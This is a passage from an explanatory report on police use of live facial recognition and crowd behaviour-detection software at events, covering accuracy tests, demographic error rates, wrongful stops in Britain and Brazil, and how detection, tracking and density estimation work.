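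No law requires police to use a threshold of 0.64. Suffolk Police, which uses the same software as Essex, has suggested that it might lower its threshold to look for suspects just after a terrorist attack, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads national police work on facial recognition, made a similar suggestion in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. If a force using NeoFace lowered the threshold to 0.56 with a watch-list of 10,000, it would get about 65 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000, most of them probably for Black people.

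But a force that is looking for a few attackers doesn't need 10,000 pictures. With a list of five, the chance of any false alert in that crowd would be about 3%. The chance would be higher if the force had only blurred CCTV stills of the suspects, since poor watch-list pictures tend to cause false alerts. Even so, a force that lowers the threshold in an emergency should also use a much shorter list.

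### The 2026 test of Corsight Apollo 4

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the video from 2022 to test the Corsight software. It covered 401 test subjects aged 12 to 76, who had each walked past the cameras about ten times on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus or on Queen Street in Cardiff. The watch-list contained their photographs and about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

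The NPL first ran the video against the full watch-list to see how many test subjects the software found. Then it removed the test subjects' photographs from the list and ran the video again, so any match with a test subject had to be false. It scaled the false alert rates down to lists of 18,000 and 1,800.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts in the test | Expected rate, list of 18,000 | Expected rate, list of 1,800 |
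|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts, while the share of people found falls slowly. The results differed between groups. The false alert rates are for the full list of 180,000, and would be about a tenth as high for a list of 18,000.

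| Group | Found at 55 | False alert rate at 55 | False alert rate at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian female | 89.2% | 0% | 4.34% |
| Asian male | 92.4% | 0.22% | 2.00% |
| Black female | 87.8% | 0.83% | 10.24% |
| Black male | 94.3% | 0.20% | 3.14% |
| White female | 88.8% | 0% | 0.24% |
| White male | 86.5% | 0% | 0.35% |
| All female | 88.4% | 0.25% | 4.31% |
| All male | 90.3% | 0.10% | 1.52% |
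| Age 12–20 | 86.9% | 0% | 1.21% |
| Age 21–29 | 87.6% | 0.73% | 5.54% |
| Age 30–41 | 92.2% | 0% | 4.16% |
| Age 42–76 | 90.4% | 0% | 0.88% |

At 55, the differences in how many people the software found were not statistically significant. Location may explain some of them. The software found 84% of test subjects on one Oxford Street day and 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black test subjects attended the Piccadilly day than any other.

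The differences in false alerts at 55 were not significant either, but this is weak evidence of fairness. Only three people set off the seven false alerts, which is too few to compare ethnic groups, and the percentages imply that one Black woman set off five of them. At 40, where the software makes enough mistakes to compare, it wrongly flagged Black women and girls about 40 times as often as white ones. Police would not normally use such a low setting, but the test was too small to rule out a similar tendency at 55.

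The NPL considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are statistically insignificant or too small to matter in practice. It based its limit for the second test on the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), which advises that fewer than one passer-by in 1,000 should set off a false alert. The software failed at a threshold of 50 with a watch-list of 18,000, because the expected rate for Black women and girls was about one in 375. It passed at the same threshold with a list of 1,800. A longer watch-list can therefore make an otherwise acceptable setting unfair.

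Essex Police decided to keep the setting at 55. The force says Paul Taylor, the national police science adviser, told it not to go below 50 without an exceptional need, and not to go above 55 because it would miss dangerous offenders. Staying at 55 may be sensible on a quiet high street, but a higher setting looks better for a mass event. In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 20 people from a watch-list of 18,000, moving from 55 to 60 would lose about half a correct alert on average and prevent about 12 false ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they are estimated from a handful of errors.

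### Why an Essex test found only half the listed people

In 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the Corsight system with 188 actors, who walked past working police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the list at the same threshold of 55. At that rate, it would find about ten of 20 listed people in a crowd, instead of 18.

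The two tests also produced different findings on bias. In Chelmsford the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and more likely to recognise men than women. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said this deserved further investigation (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Under such a system, a Black offender is more likely to be caught than a white one, even if the system never flags an innocent person.

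False alerts were very rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. If ethnicity made no difference, a result at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Essex Police nevertheless wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six people are too few to prove bias, but the result is some evidence of it.

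When the force consulted Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), its members suggested bringing both research teams together to work out why their results differed. One plausible reason is that the NPL tested only the algorithm, using video from well-placed cameras, while the Cambridge researchers tested the whole deployment, including the vans, the cameras and the light on the day. The NPL's test subjects had also been photographed the same day and told not to look down at their phones as they approached. If this explanation is right, the Cambridge figure is a better guide to what a mobile system would achieve at an event. But it comes from one town, and a force with better equipment might do much better.

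Essex Police paused its deployments and Corsight changed the software. Since the restart, the force has scanned 353,000 faces without reporting a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*. This is encouraging on false alerts but doesn't resolve the Cambridge finding, because ordinary use cannot show how many listed people walked past unnoticed. The College of Policing explains that the only way to measure this is to put known people on a list and send them past the cameras.

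### Whom the tests leave out

In *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) object that the NPL's sample contained too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although the police use the technology on children. The criticism is fair, because the under-18s in the test were police cadets who all came on the busiest day, so Mansfield could not separate the effect of their age from the effects of their height and the crowd.

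Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, raised a different objection, saying that police in England and Wales were "marking their own homework". His criticism applies more to the counts that forces publish from their own deployments than to the work of the NPL, which is independent of the police and follows international standards for biometric testing. But the police did commission the NPL's tests, run the cameras and supply the custody images.

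Mansfield acknowledged other limits. His photographs were at most a day or two old, whereas police lists can contain pictures taken years earlier, and software generally recognises people more easily from recent photographs. However, compression had reduced the quality of the saved video somewhat, which may have made the results worse than they would have been live.

### What the NIST scores measure

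The best-known scores come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from around the world. According to the University of Reading, the top 16 algorithms on its leaderboard all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when false positives are held at 0.3%. Canmetin and colleagues cite accuracy figures of up to 99.95%. The 0.3% false positive rate is higher than the NPL's 0.017%, but the error per comparison is far lower because NIST searches collections of up to 12 million faces.

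Most of NIST's pictures are police mugshots, taken in good light while people stand still and face the camera. Another 14% come from webcams at service desks, where people are also close to the camera and usually cooperative. None of the pictures show people walking behind someone taller or looking at a phone. Canmetin and colleagues also consider NIST's collections too small, because some companies search hundreds of millions of faces. Collection size matters little for events, where the watch-list rarely exceeds 20,000 faces, though it does matter for internet searches.

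Buyers can use the NIST scores to rule out poor algorithms, but not to predict how many wanted people a camera will find at a festival. A single accuracy percentage is even less helpful. In a crowd of 100,000 that includes 20 people on the watch-list, a system that never raised an alert would be 99.98% accurate without finding any of them.

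## What live facial recognition has found at events

Police have used live facial recognition at events for 25 years, but have rarely published enough data to show what it achieved. Arrest counts mean little without the number of faces scanned, the number of false alerts and an estimate of how many people on the watch-list the system missed. The most complete figures come from Cardiff and London.

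### Early deployments

At the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa, facial recognition software reportedly flagged 19 of the roughly 100,000 people it scanned as having criminal records for minor offences such as ticket touting. The police stopped none of the 19, so nobody found out whether the matches were correct.

London's Metropolitan Police first trialled live facial recognition in 2016 and 2017 at Notting Hill Carnival, a large Caribbean street festival held in west London every August. The 2016 trial found nobody. The 2017 trial reportedly produced about 35 false alerts and one correct one, but the watchlist was out of date and the police no longer wanted that person.

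The Russian company Rostec claimed about 180 detentions for the 2018 World Cup. Without the number of alerts, it is impossible to tell how many people the police stopped by mistake, or whether a "detention" meant an arrest or a brief identity check.

### Cardiff in 2017 and 2018

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, then at a series of smaller events. The Home Office helped pay for the project on condition that Cardiff University evaluated it. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) combined the system's records with the operators' logbooks and many hours of observation in the police vans.

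| Event | Pictures on the list | Alerts | Judged correct by operators | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final (4 days) | about 1,200 | 2,632 | 78 | 1 |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl (2 days) | 472 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | 608 | 60 | 5 | 2 |
| Autumn rugby internationals (4 matches) | 502 to 1,261 | 91 | 13 | 4 |
| Kasabian concert | 442 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Six Nations rugby (3 matches) | not published | 48 | 22 | 5 |

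The police published slightly different figures for the Champions League final, with 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct and the rest (93%) were false. Operators often did not record their decisions, which may explain the difference. But they explicitly rejected about 1,900 alerts at the final, so the system performed badly by either set of figures.

The police did not record how many faces they scanned. More than 310,000 people were in Cardiff on the day of the final. If the system had scanned each of them once, about one person in 135 would have set off a false alert, based on the police figures.

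Much of the trouble came from the watch-list. The police had collected pictures from Spanish, Italian and other European agencies, and added some from social media and surveillance. Many of the people pictured were squinting, smiling or turning their heads. Fifteen entries on the list produced more than a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of those 15 used pictures taken outside custody.

The match threshold was also too low. NEC, the supplier, had recommended 0.55, and more than 1,600 of the 2,632 alerts scored 0.57 or less. The laptops were too slow for the crowd. One alert reached the operators 90 seconds after the system made the match, and an operator called the tool "operationally useless".

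Later events went better, but the number of alerts that operators judged correct overstates the system's accuracy. At the Six Nations matches, operators accepted 22 of 48 alerts. Officers then arrested five of the people flagged and found that seven others were the wrong person. The other ten outcomes were unclear or missing, so at most 15 of the 48 alerts were correct, and possibly only five.

### Notting Hill Carnival in 2025 and 2026

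The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition at Carnival again in 2025. The Independent reported that the force placed the cameras on the approaches so it could spot suspects before crowds gathered. The cameras identified 98 people and led to 61 of the 528 arrests that weekend, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Notting Hill Carnival policing operation*. Officers also checked 30 registered sex offenders.

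In 2026 the force used more cameras. The totals below add up the results its log gives for each site at Carnival and the other events up to mid-October. The watchlists had between 17,232 and 18,749 entries, and the threshold was always 0.64.

| Event in 2026 | Faces scanned (estimate) | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haringey, 22 February | 33,300 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| King's Cross, 16 May | 13,100 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
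| Carnival, 30 August | 127,800 | 97 | 0 | 58 |
| Carnival, 31 August | 165,000 | 124 | 1 | 71 |
| Arsenal v Chelsea, 6 September | 10,500 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Millwall v West Ham, 19 September | 7,200 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The Metropolitan Police log shows 221 alerts, one of them false, and 129 arrests over the two days of Carnival. The force's press release gives 214 alerts and 121 arrests, and nobody has explained the difference. On either count, roughly one in five of the 636 arrests at Carnival followed a facial recognition alert.

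About 93 alerts did not lead to an arrest. Most of these were probably checks on registered sex offenders. Officers stopped 86 offenders to see whether they were obeying their conditions, and arrested seven for a breach. In the other 79 or so cases, the system worked as the police intended, but people who were obeying their conditions had to answer an officer's questions on the way to a street party.

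The choice of Carnival is controversial for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Garbett objected to scanning people at an event "rooted in anti-racist history and Black Caribbean culture", and said many Black Londoners already felt over-policed. She also cited a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which found that younger people and Asian, Black and mixed-race Londoners were much more likely to say they would stay away from an event with these cameras. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, and nobody seems to have measured whether any of these people stayed away.

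The police reply that the great majority of visitors come to enjoy themselves and that the cameras help to protect them. In 2025 they also stressed that the cameras stood outside the event boundary, but that is little comfort to someone who has to pass a camera to get in. In 2026 the force announced more cameras "at Carnival and on the approaches".

### Why the results improved

In 2017 the Cardiff system produced about 2,000 false alerts with a list of 1,200 pictures. In 2026 the London system produced one false alert at Carnival, with a list more than 15 times as long. A longer list should produce more false alerts, so the technology and the way police use it must have improved a great deal.

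The Cardiff evaluators saw part of this improvement at the Joshua fight in October 2017, where most of the laptops still ran NEC's old algorithm and one ran its replacement. Both algorithms received the same live video, and the new one repeatedly raised alerts that the old one missed. As daylight faded, the new algorithm still found most of the faces in the picture when the old one found none, but it too failed in full darkness. The London force now uses an even later NEC algorithm.

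The forces also raised their thresholds. South Wales Police moved from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.60 within months, and both forces now use 0.64. Scores from different versions of the software may not be quite comparable, but at the 2017 final a threshold of 0.58 would have removed more than 60% of the alerts with the same algorithm.

After the final, South Wales Police also began putting only good custody photographs on its lists, and started a programme to improve the way its officers took them. But one woman's listed picture produced ten false alerts over the rugby season, even though there was nothing obviously wrong with it. The evaluators suspected that some people have a type of face that the software confuses with many others.

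Camera placement is harder to assess because nobody has tested different sites at the same event. In Cardiff, officers used to ordinary CCTV tended to zoom out to follow people's behaviour, but the software needed a close view of their faces. A street leading to an event is probably easier to cover than a packed square, since people walk towards the camera and block one another less, although the camera captures only the people who take that street.

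The share of correct alerts also rose because more people on the lists were there to find. The 2017 list included foreign football supporters who may never have travelled to Cardiff. London's lists contain thousands of people the local police and courts are looking for, and many of them live nearby.

### False alerts per face and per alert

*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) states that the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and received 2,077 alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, the period covered by the force's annual report. Ten of the alerts were false. The force gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate is about 0.5%.

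The often quoted figure of 12 false alerts covers the calendar year 2025. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, gave it in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The two figures are compatible because their periods only partly overlap.

The false alert rate per face measures how likely an innocent passer-by is to set off an alert, and an officer can use the rate per alert to judge how far to trust one. Both are useful, but the rate per face looks good whenever the crowd is large, even if the cameras achieve nothing.

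In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and found nobody. The system raised one alert, which was false, as Big Brother Watch (2026) reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. The false alert rate was 0.0003% per face scanned, even though the only alert was wrong.

At Carnival in 2026, the Metropolitan Police scanned slightly fewer faces and again had one false alert, but also had about 220 correct ones. So one deployment can have a precision of zero and another more than 99%, even when their error rates per face are the same.

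The share of alerts that are false can also mislead, especially when there are few alerts. London's rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The force used the technology only three times in 2020, and seven false alerts out of eight would produce the first figure. The improvement is real, but its exact size is not very informative.

### Who is wrongly flagged

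Eight of the ten people the London system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. In its annual report, the force called this a very small sample and said any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant, BBC News reported.

Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who passed the cameras were Black, which the force doesn't know. In the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black. The share among people passing the cameras was probably higher, since Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 were in wards with a below-average share of white residents.

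If 30% of the people scanned were Black and ethnicity made no difference to the software, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would concern Black people would be about 0.2%. If 40% were Black, the chance would be about 1%. It would reach 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if about half of the people scanned were Black. The force's claim is therefore hard to accept without evidence about the ethnicity of the people scanned.

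The make-up of the watch-list may also contribute to the imbalance. Software most easily confuses people who look alike, so if Black people are overrepresented on the list, Black passers-by have more chances of a false match. The effect on them is the same whatever the cause. But ten mistakes among three million faces is very few, and the far more numerous correct alerts probably have more influence on how different communities experience the cameras.

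There is less evidence about ethnic differences from events. The Cardiff evaluators did not test for them, and the London log doesn't record the ethnicity of the one person wrongly flagged at Carnival in 2026.

### From an alert to a stop

One arrest at the Six Nations matches shows how the process works when it goes well. Late in 2017, a man committed a violent offence at a nightclub. The police ran CCTV pictures through retrospective facial recognition, identified a suspect and obtained a warrant for his arrest. In February 2018 the live system picked him out as he walked down Queen Street in central Cardiff.

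In a case like this, the operators in the van hear a sound and see the camera image and the watch-list image side by side. The Cardiff operators compared the eyes, nose, mouth, jaw and hairline. They also read what the person was wanted for, which they said helped, although it has no bearing on whether two faces match.

If the operators believed the match, they had to find the person again in the street. Often one of them described the face on the screen while the other looked out of the van. This was hard because the cameras were zoomed in so closely that the picture gave few clues to where the person was standing, and at a rugby match many people wear the same red shirt. Sometimes no one could make the stop because the officers had been called away to another job.

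Officers who reached a flagged person asked for a name and identification and explained the alert. If the alert was a mistake, they often invited the person into the van to see the two pictures. Most people took this well, and some agreed that there was a resemblance. But a woman in her early twenties was upset that the system had confused her with someone of about 50, and one man came back later to ask whether the police would keep stopping him.

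Early evidence gives little support to police forces' view that the operator's decision is a safeguard against the software's mistakes. At the Six Nations, officers stopped the wrong person in seven of the 12 cases with a clear outcome, each time after an operator had looked at both pictures and accepted the match.

The London trials produced a similar result. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of them between June 2018 and February 2019, in Soho, Romford and Stratford. These were ordinary shopping and nightlife areas, but the officers followed much the same procedure as at events. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), they counted 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Only eight of those stopped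 were the people the police were looking for.

The widely reported figure of 81% inaccuracy counts the four people who got away as errors, although some of those matches may have been correct. The 14 mistaken stops out of 22 are more informative about how well officers checked the system's alerts. Fussey and Murray observed that officers tended to presume they should intervene after an alert, although they were supposed to decide for themselves.

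Operators now see far fewer false alerts, but it isn't clear that they have become better at recognising them. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the London system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers left four of them alone, possibly because operators recognised the error, and spoke briefly to the other six. They arrested none of the ten.

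Better software may even make an officer's check of an alert harder. A high threshold removes the obvious mistakes, such as a woman matched with a much older one, and leaves those in which the two people look alike. Officers will also soon learn to trust the alerts if 199 in 200 are correct.

When the London system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother in 2024, officers kept him for about 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. The experience left him "distressed, angry, and fearful of being wrongly identified again", according to a court summary quoted in The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*.

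People stopped after an alert do not automatically receive a written record. Garbett asked the Mayor of London whether they could have one, for example to show an employer why they were late. The mayor answered that the police did not have to make a record when they only stopped and spoke to someone.

### Brazil and the Sergipe case

Brazilian police have used live facial recognition at carnivals and in football stadiums on a larger scale than British police have. They made their first well-known arrest in Salvador in 2019, when the system identified a man wanted for murder who was attending Carnival in women's clothes.

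That same year, police in Feira de Santana, another city in Bahia, used cameras at a four-day street carnival. Pablo Nunes, a researcher at the Brazilian network Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, reported that the system scanned more than 1.3 million faces and raised 903 alerts, which led police to serve 18 warrants and make 15 arrests. More than 96% of the alerts led to neither. Some of these may have been correct matches, since officers can lose a person in a crowd, but the police did not publish how many.

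The best-known mistake happened in the north-eastern state of Sergipe in April 2024. João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, was watching the state football championship final in Aracaju when the software matched him with a wanted man. Police led him out of the stand in front of the crowd, searched and questioned him, and let him go once his documents showed he was someone else.

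Bastos posted about the incident on social media, and the story spread quickly. The state governor then suspended the police's use of facial recognition. A few months earlier, at a street festival also in Aracaju, police had stopped a woman twice because of false matches, and the second time they handcuffed her.

Bastos's identity documents cleared up the mistake, as Thompson's should have done in London. The officers could have asked Bastos for them at his seat, or waited until he went to buy a drink. Instead, thousands of people watched the police take him away, and few will have learned that he had done nothing wrong. A false alert at a stadium can therefore do more damage than one in a shopping street, even if the police correct it just as quickly.

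### Listed people who walk past

The London log has no column for people on the watch-list who passed a camera without setting off an alert, because ordinary use of the system cannot reveal them.

South Wales Police tried to solve this problem in 2017 by adding a list of its own officers. The force would know roughly when they were near a camera, and could check whether the system detected them. But at the Champions League final, the system produced 367 alerts for this list, of which operators rejected 196 and recorded no decision on another 157. At later events the records became so unreliable that the evaluators left the officers out of their results.

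Davies and colleagues then ran their own small trial at the Wales v Italy match in March 2018. Seven volunteers put their pictures on the list and walked past the cameras more than 90 times in total, at different speeds and wearing various hats, scarves and glasses. The system recognised them 76% of the time. The evaluators also reported 81%, but only by excluding walks straight towards the camera, where the system did unexpectedly badly. There was no good reason to exclude these, so 76% is the fairer result.

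The system failed half the time to recognise a volunteer who had blinked and tried not to laugh while posing for his picture. A baseball cap pulled down over the face could prevent recognition completely.

The trial didn't cover the worst conditions. When the crowd left the Scotland match a few weeks earlier and poured down Queen Street, the software stopped detecting faces for about 15 to 20 minutes. Anyone on the list could have walked past during that time, and the log of alerts would not show it.

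Live facial recognition could miss many listed people at a large event. At Carnival in 2026, the system produced about 220 correct alerts. If it found 80% of the listed people who passed the cameras, which is close to the laboratory result at the same threshold, it missed about 55. If it found only half, as a different product did in the Chelmsford test, it missed about 220. These estimates exclude people who arrived by a street without cameras.

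Repeating the Cardiff trial with a few dozen volunteers at each large event would cost very little compared with an operation involving 7,000 officers a day.

### What the arrests show

The arrests show that the system can find wanted people in a crowd, including some whom police had failed to find for years. In the year to September 2025, it led to 962 arrests in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of these concerned violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. Such arrests are valuable even if they do not make an event safer.

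Most of the arrests were for existing cases. The courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the force wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Garbett notes that theft and similar offences were the most common reason for arrest, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. The annual report lists no arrests for terrorism. One of the force's leading examples was a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004, when she was about 15.

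The Metropolitan Police has not published a breakdown by offence for Carnival. In reply to a freedom of information request about 2025, it said its published tables did not include the type of crime, but that it hoped to add this in future.

Carnival seems to make little difference to how many people the cameras find. In 2026 the cameras there ran for about 71 hours across all the sites and led to one arrest every 33 minutes. A six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, a shopping area in south London, led to one every 35 minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The similar rates suggest that the police were mostly catching the sort of people they would catch on any busy street, and give no sign that the cameras were picking out people who had come to Carnival to cause trouble.

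The police claim that live facial recognition prevents harm. Sims reported that in 2025 people wanted for serious and violent offences were arrested before they could join Carnival and potentially cause harm. The arrests may have prevented violence, since a person wanted for a stabbing is more likely than most people to commit another. But there is no published case in which live facial recognition prevented an attack on an event. Such a case might be secret, although forces that publicise shoplifting arrests would have every reason to publicise a prevented attack.

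The closest example of a prevented crime comes from the Kasabian concert in Cardiff in December 2017. The police had made a list of suspected phone thieves and pickpockets from around Britain. The system led officers to three suspects. Officers ordered two to leave and arrested the third, who was wearing a woman's swimsuit under his clothes, a common way for pickpockets to hide stolen phones. By the next day nobody had reported a lost or stolen phone, compared with more than 20 at previous concerts.

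This result is promising, and the list was unusually well suited to the event, but the evidence comes from a single concert. The police had also announced the operation in advance and put officers inside the venue, and either step might have kept thieves away without any cameras. Davies and colleagues could not measure what effect, if any, the technology had on crime in general.

The police also say that serious violence at Carnival was lower in 2025 and 2026 than in earlier years. Officers dealt with four stabbings or slashings in each of those two years, none of them life-threatening. Nobody can say how much of the fall, if any, was due to the cameras, because the police were doing many other things at the same time. In 2026 they used bail conditions to ban more than 330 people from attending, arrested a suspected robbery gang a few days beforehand, and had special powers to search people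 for weapons. Searches found 68 weapons, including a handgun. The organisers also improved their stewarding.

The Croydon pilot has a similar weakness. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Without a comparable area that had no cameras, these figures cannot show whether crime would have fallen anyway. Even with such a comparison, the result would be weak evidence about events.

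No published study appears to compare events that used live facial recognition with similar events that did not. Such a study would not be difficult to run. A large stadium or concert hall holds dozens of comparable events a year. The police could choose at random which events use the cameras, keep the number of officers the same, and count thefts, assaults and arrests at all of them.

Such a study would also need to include officer time. The Metropolitan Police says live facial recognition lets the same number of officers make more arrests, but it has refused to say how many officers a deployment needs and does not record the hours they spend on it. Without those figures, it is unclear whether officers would find more people with outstanding warrants by waiting beside a camera van or by knocking on those people's doors.

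## How software detects behaviour in a crowd

Behaviour detection doesn't need a watch-list, but somebody has to decide in advance which events matter and describe each one in terms a computer can measure, such as position, speed or the number of people per square metre. It is fairly easy to describe a person being on a railway track in these terms, but much harder to describe a person having fallen over.

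### The eight events on the French list

The eight events that software could flag in the Paris 2024 trial appear in CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a guide from the French data protection authority:

- an abandoned object
- the presence or use of a weapon
- a person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
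- a crowd movement, such as a surge
- too many people in one place
- the start of a fire.

Companies bidding for the contract had to offer software that could detect intrusions, crowd movements and excessive density, according to the Comité d'évaluation. Detecting abandoned objects, weapons, people on the ground and fires was optional. Wintics left out weapons because it didn't think its software was good enough at finding them.

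Critics objected that choosing which events the software should detect is already a subjective decision about what counts as a risk. *Contribution extérieure* (Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues, 2023), a submission from five associations to France's Constitutional Council, cites the software company Evitech, whose list of "suspicious" behaviour includes stopping often, crouching, walking too slowly and staying in one place too long. The French rules did not allow the software to look for any of these, so the trial was much narrower than what the industry sells. But software that looks for people on the ground can also pick out rough sleepers.

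The list applied only to the trial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) names algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures of a new French security law, most of which the Constitutional Council approved in the summer of 2026.

### Boxes, tracks and rules

A typical system starts with an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person, vehicle or bag in a frame of video. The detector labels each box and gives it a confidence score, and the system drops boxes with low scores.

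Developers train the network on many labelled examples. A single high-definition frame has more than two million pixels, so they can't write down what a person looks like in every picture. Piédallu and colleagues point out that developers can correct a wrong answer but often cannot tell how the network reached it.

Next, a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. One common way is to measure how much two boxes overlap:

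overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover

If a box in the new frame overlaps strongly with one in the previous frame, the tracker treats them as the same person and keeps the same temporary number. Many trackers also predict where each person should be in the new frame, which helps when someone else briefly blocks the view.

Finally, the system applies a rule. To detect intrusions, an operator draws a polygon on the camera picture, and the rule triggers when a person's box enters it. Many systems check only the bottom edge of the box, roughly where the feet are. A rule against staying too long adds a timer. To detect wrong-way movement, the software compares a person's movement, v, with the permitted direction, d. If v · d is negative, the person is going the wrong way. At one Olympic site, members of the Comité d'évaluation saw that a single step in the wrong direction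 could raise an alert.

Crowds disrupt rules that use a timer more than rules that detect intrusions. If person 17 disappears behind a group and the tracker labels them person 32 when they reappear, any timer restarts. An intrusion rule needs only a few good frames. This is probably one reason why the Comité d'évaluation found the French software better at detecting intrusions than abandoned bags.

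With each alert, the operator received only the camera, the time and the type of event. The French systems did not mark the part of the picture that had caused the alert. RATP would have liked such a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole picture without being influenced by the software. SNCF's approach makes the human check more independent but slower, and makes it harder to work out why the software was wrong.

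### Measuring density and sudden movement

To measure density, the software needs to know how many people there are and how much ground they occupy. If people stand far enough apart, it can draw a box around each one and count the boxes. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that projects each detected person from the camera picture onto a map of the ground. Otherwise a square metre at the back of the picture, which covers far fewer pixels, would seem to hold more people than one at the front. The map also lets the system count a person only once when they appear on two cameras. The reported average error is 3.2 people per square metre, which is far too large for a safety alarm because the true density could easily be two or eight when the system reports five.

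In a packed crowd the camera may see little more than heads, so boxes work badly. Developers then train a network to produce a density map. They mark each head in the training pictures with a dot and replace the dot with a small blur, G, whose values add up to one. If xᵢ is the position of head i, the map is:

D(x) = Σᵢ G(x − xᵢ)

Adding up the values in the density map over any part of the picture gives the number of people there, and dividing that number by the area of ground shown gives the density. *Density Estimation and Crowd Counting* (Todmal, Venkatesh and Devarangadi Sunil, 2025) uses narrow blurs for greater accuracy, because wide ones overlap when heads are close together.

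The French operators often set the density alert to more than ten people at over five per square metre. Ten people at that density take up only two square metres, so a small group at a station entrance can trigger the alert. The minimum group size prevents alerts when only two people are standing close together.

For surges, the software can measure movement without following individuals. A method called optical flow estimates how far each small patch of the picture has moved between two frames. It looks for a horizontal shift u and a vertical shift v that satisfy:

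I(x, y, t) ≈ I(x + u, y + v, t + 1)

where I is the brightness at a point. The result is a field of arrows. Todmal and colleagues use a standard version, the Farnebäck algorithm, to pick out the frames in which a crowd moves significantly. A surge rule could fire when many arrows are long and point the same way. It could also use the divergence of the field, ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, which is positive when people scatter from a point and negative when they rush towards one.

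SNCF found that the software mistook passengers leaving a full train for a crowd movement, even when nobody was hurrying, because they moved together in one direction. It also found that rapid gathering or scattering was hard to define. RATP wanted to test the software by having its own staff act out a surge in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it wasn't sure the law allowed it.

A rule based on speed also cannot detect the worst crushes, because people are packed so tightly that they can hardly move and the arrows are short. Only the density rule can detect this crowding, and it needs to do so before the crush develops.

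### Learning what is normal

A different approach, called video anomaly detection, is to train software on many hours of ordinary footage and have it flag anything unusual. In principle, this could catch a danger that nobody had thought to list.

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested a simple version on four widely used collections of surveillance video. A ready-made network turned each frame into a set of numbers, and the system stored those from normal footage. It then scored each new frame by how little it resembled the five most similar normal ones:

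anomaly score = 1 − average similarity to the five nearest normal frames

The usual measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a random unusual frame scores higher than a random normal one. A perfect system gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The average AUC was 0.704 when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same collection, but 0.499, no better than guessing, when they came from different ones. The best network had an AUC of 0.901 on one pedestrian walkway. Still using that walkway as its standard for normal, it got 0.350 on video from a university campus. It had learned what the walkway looked like, so it rated many normal campus frames as unusual.

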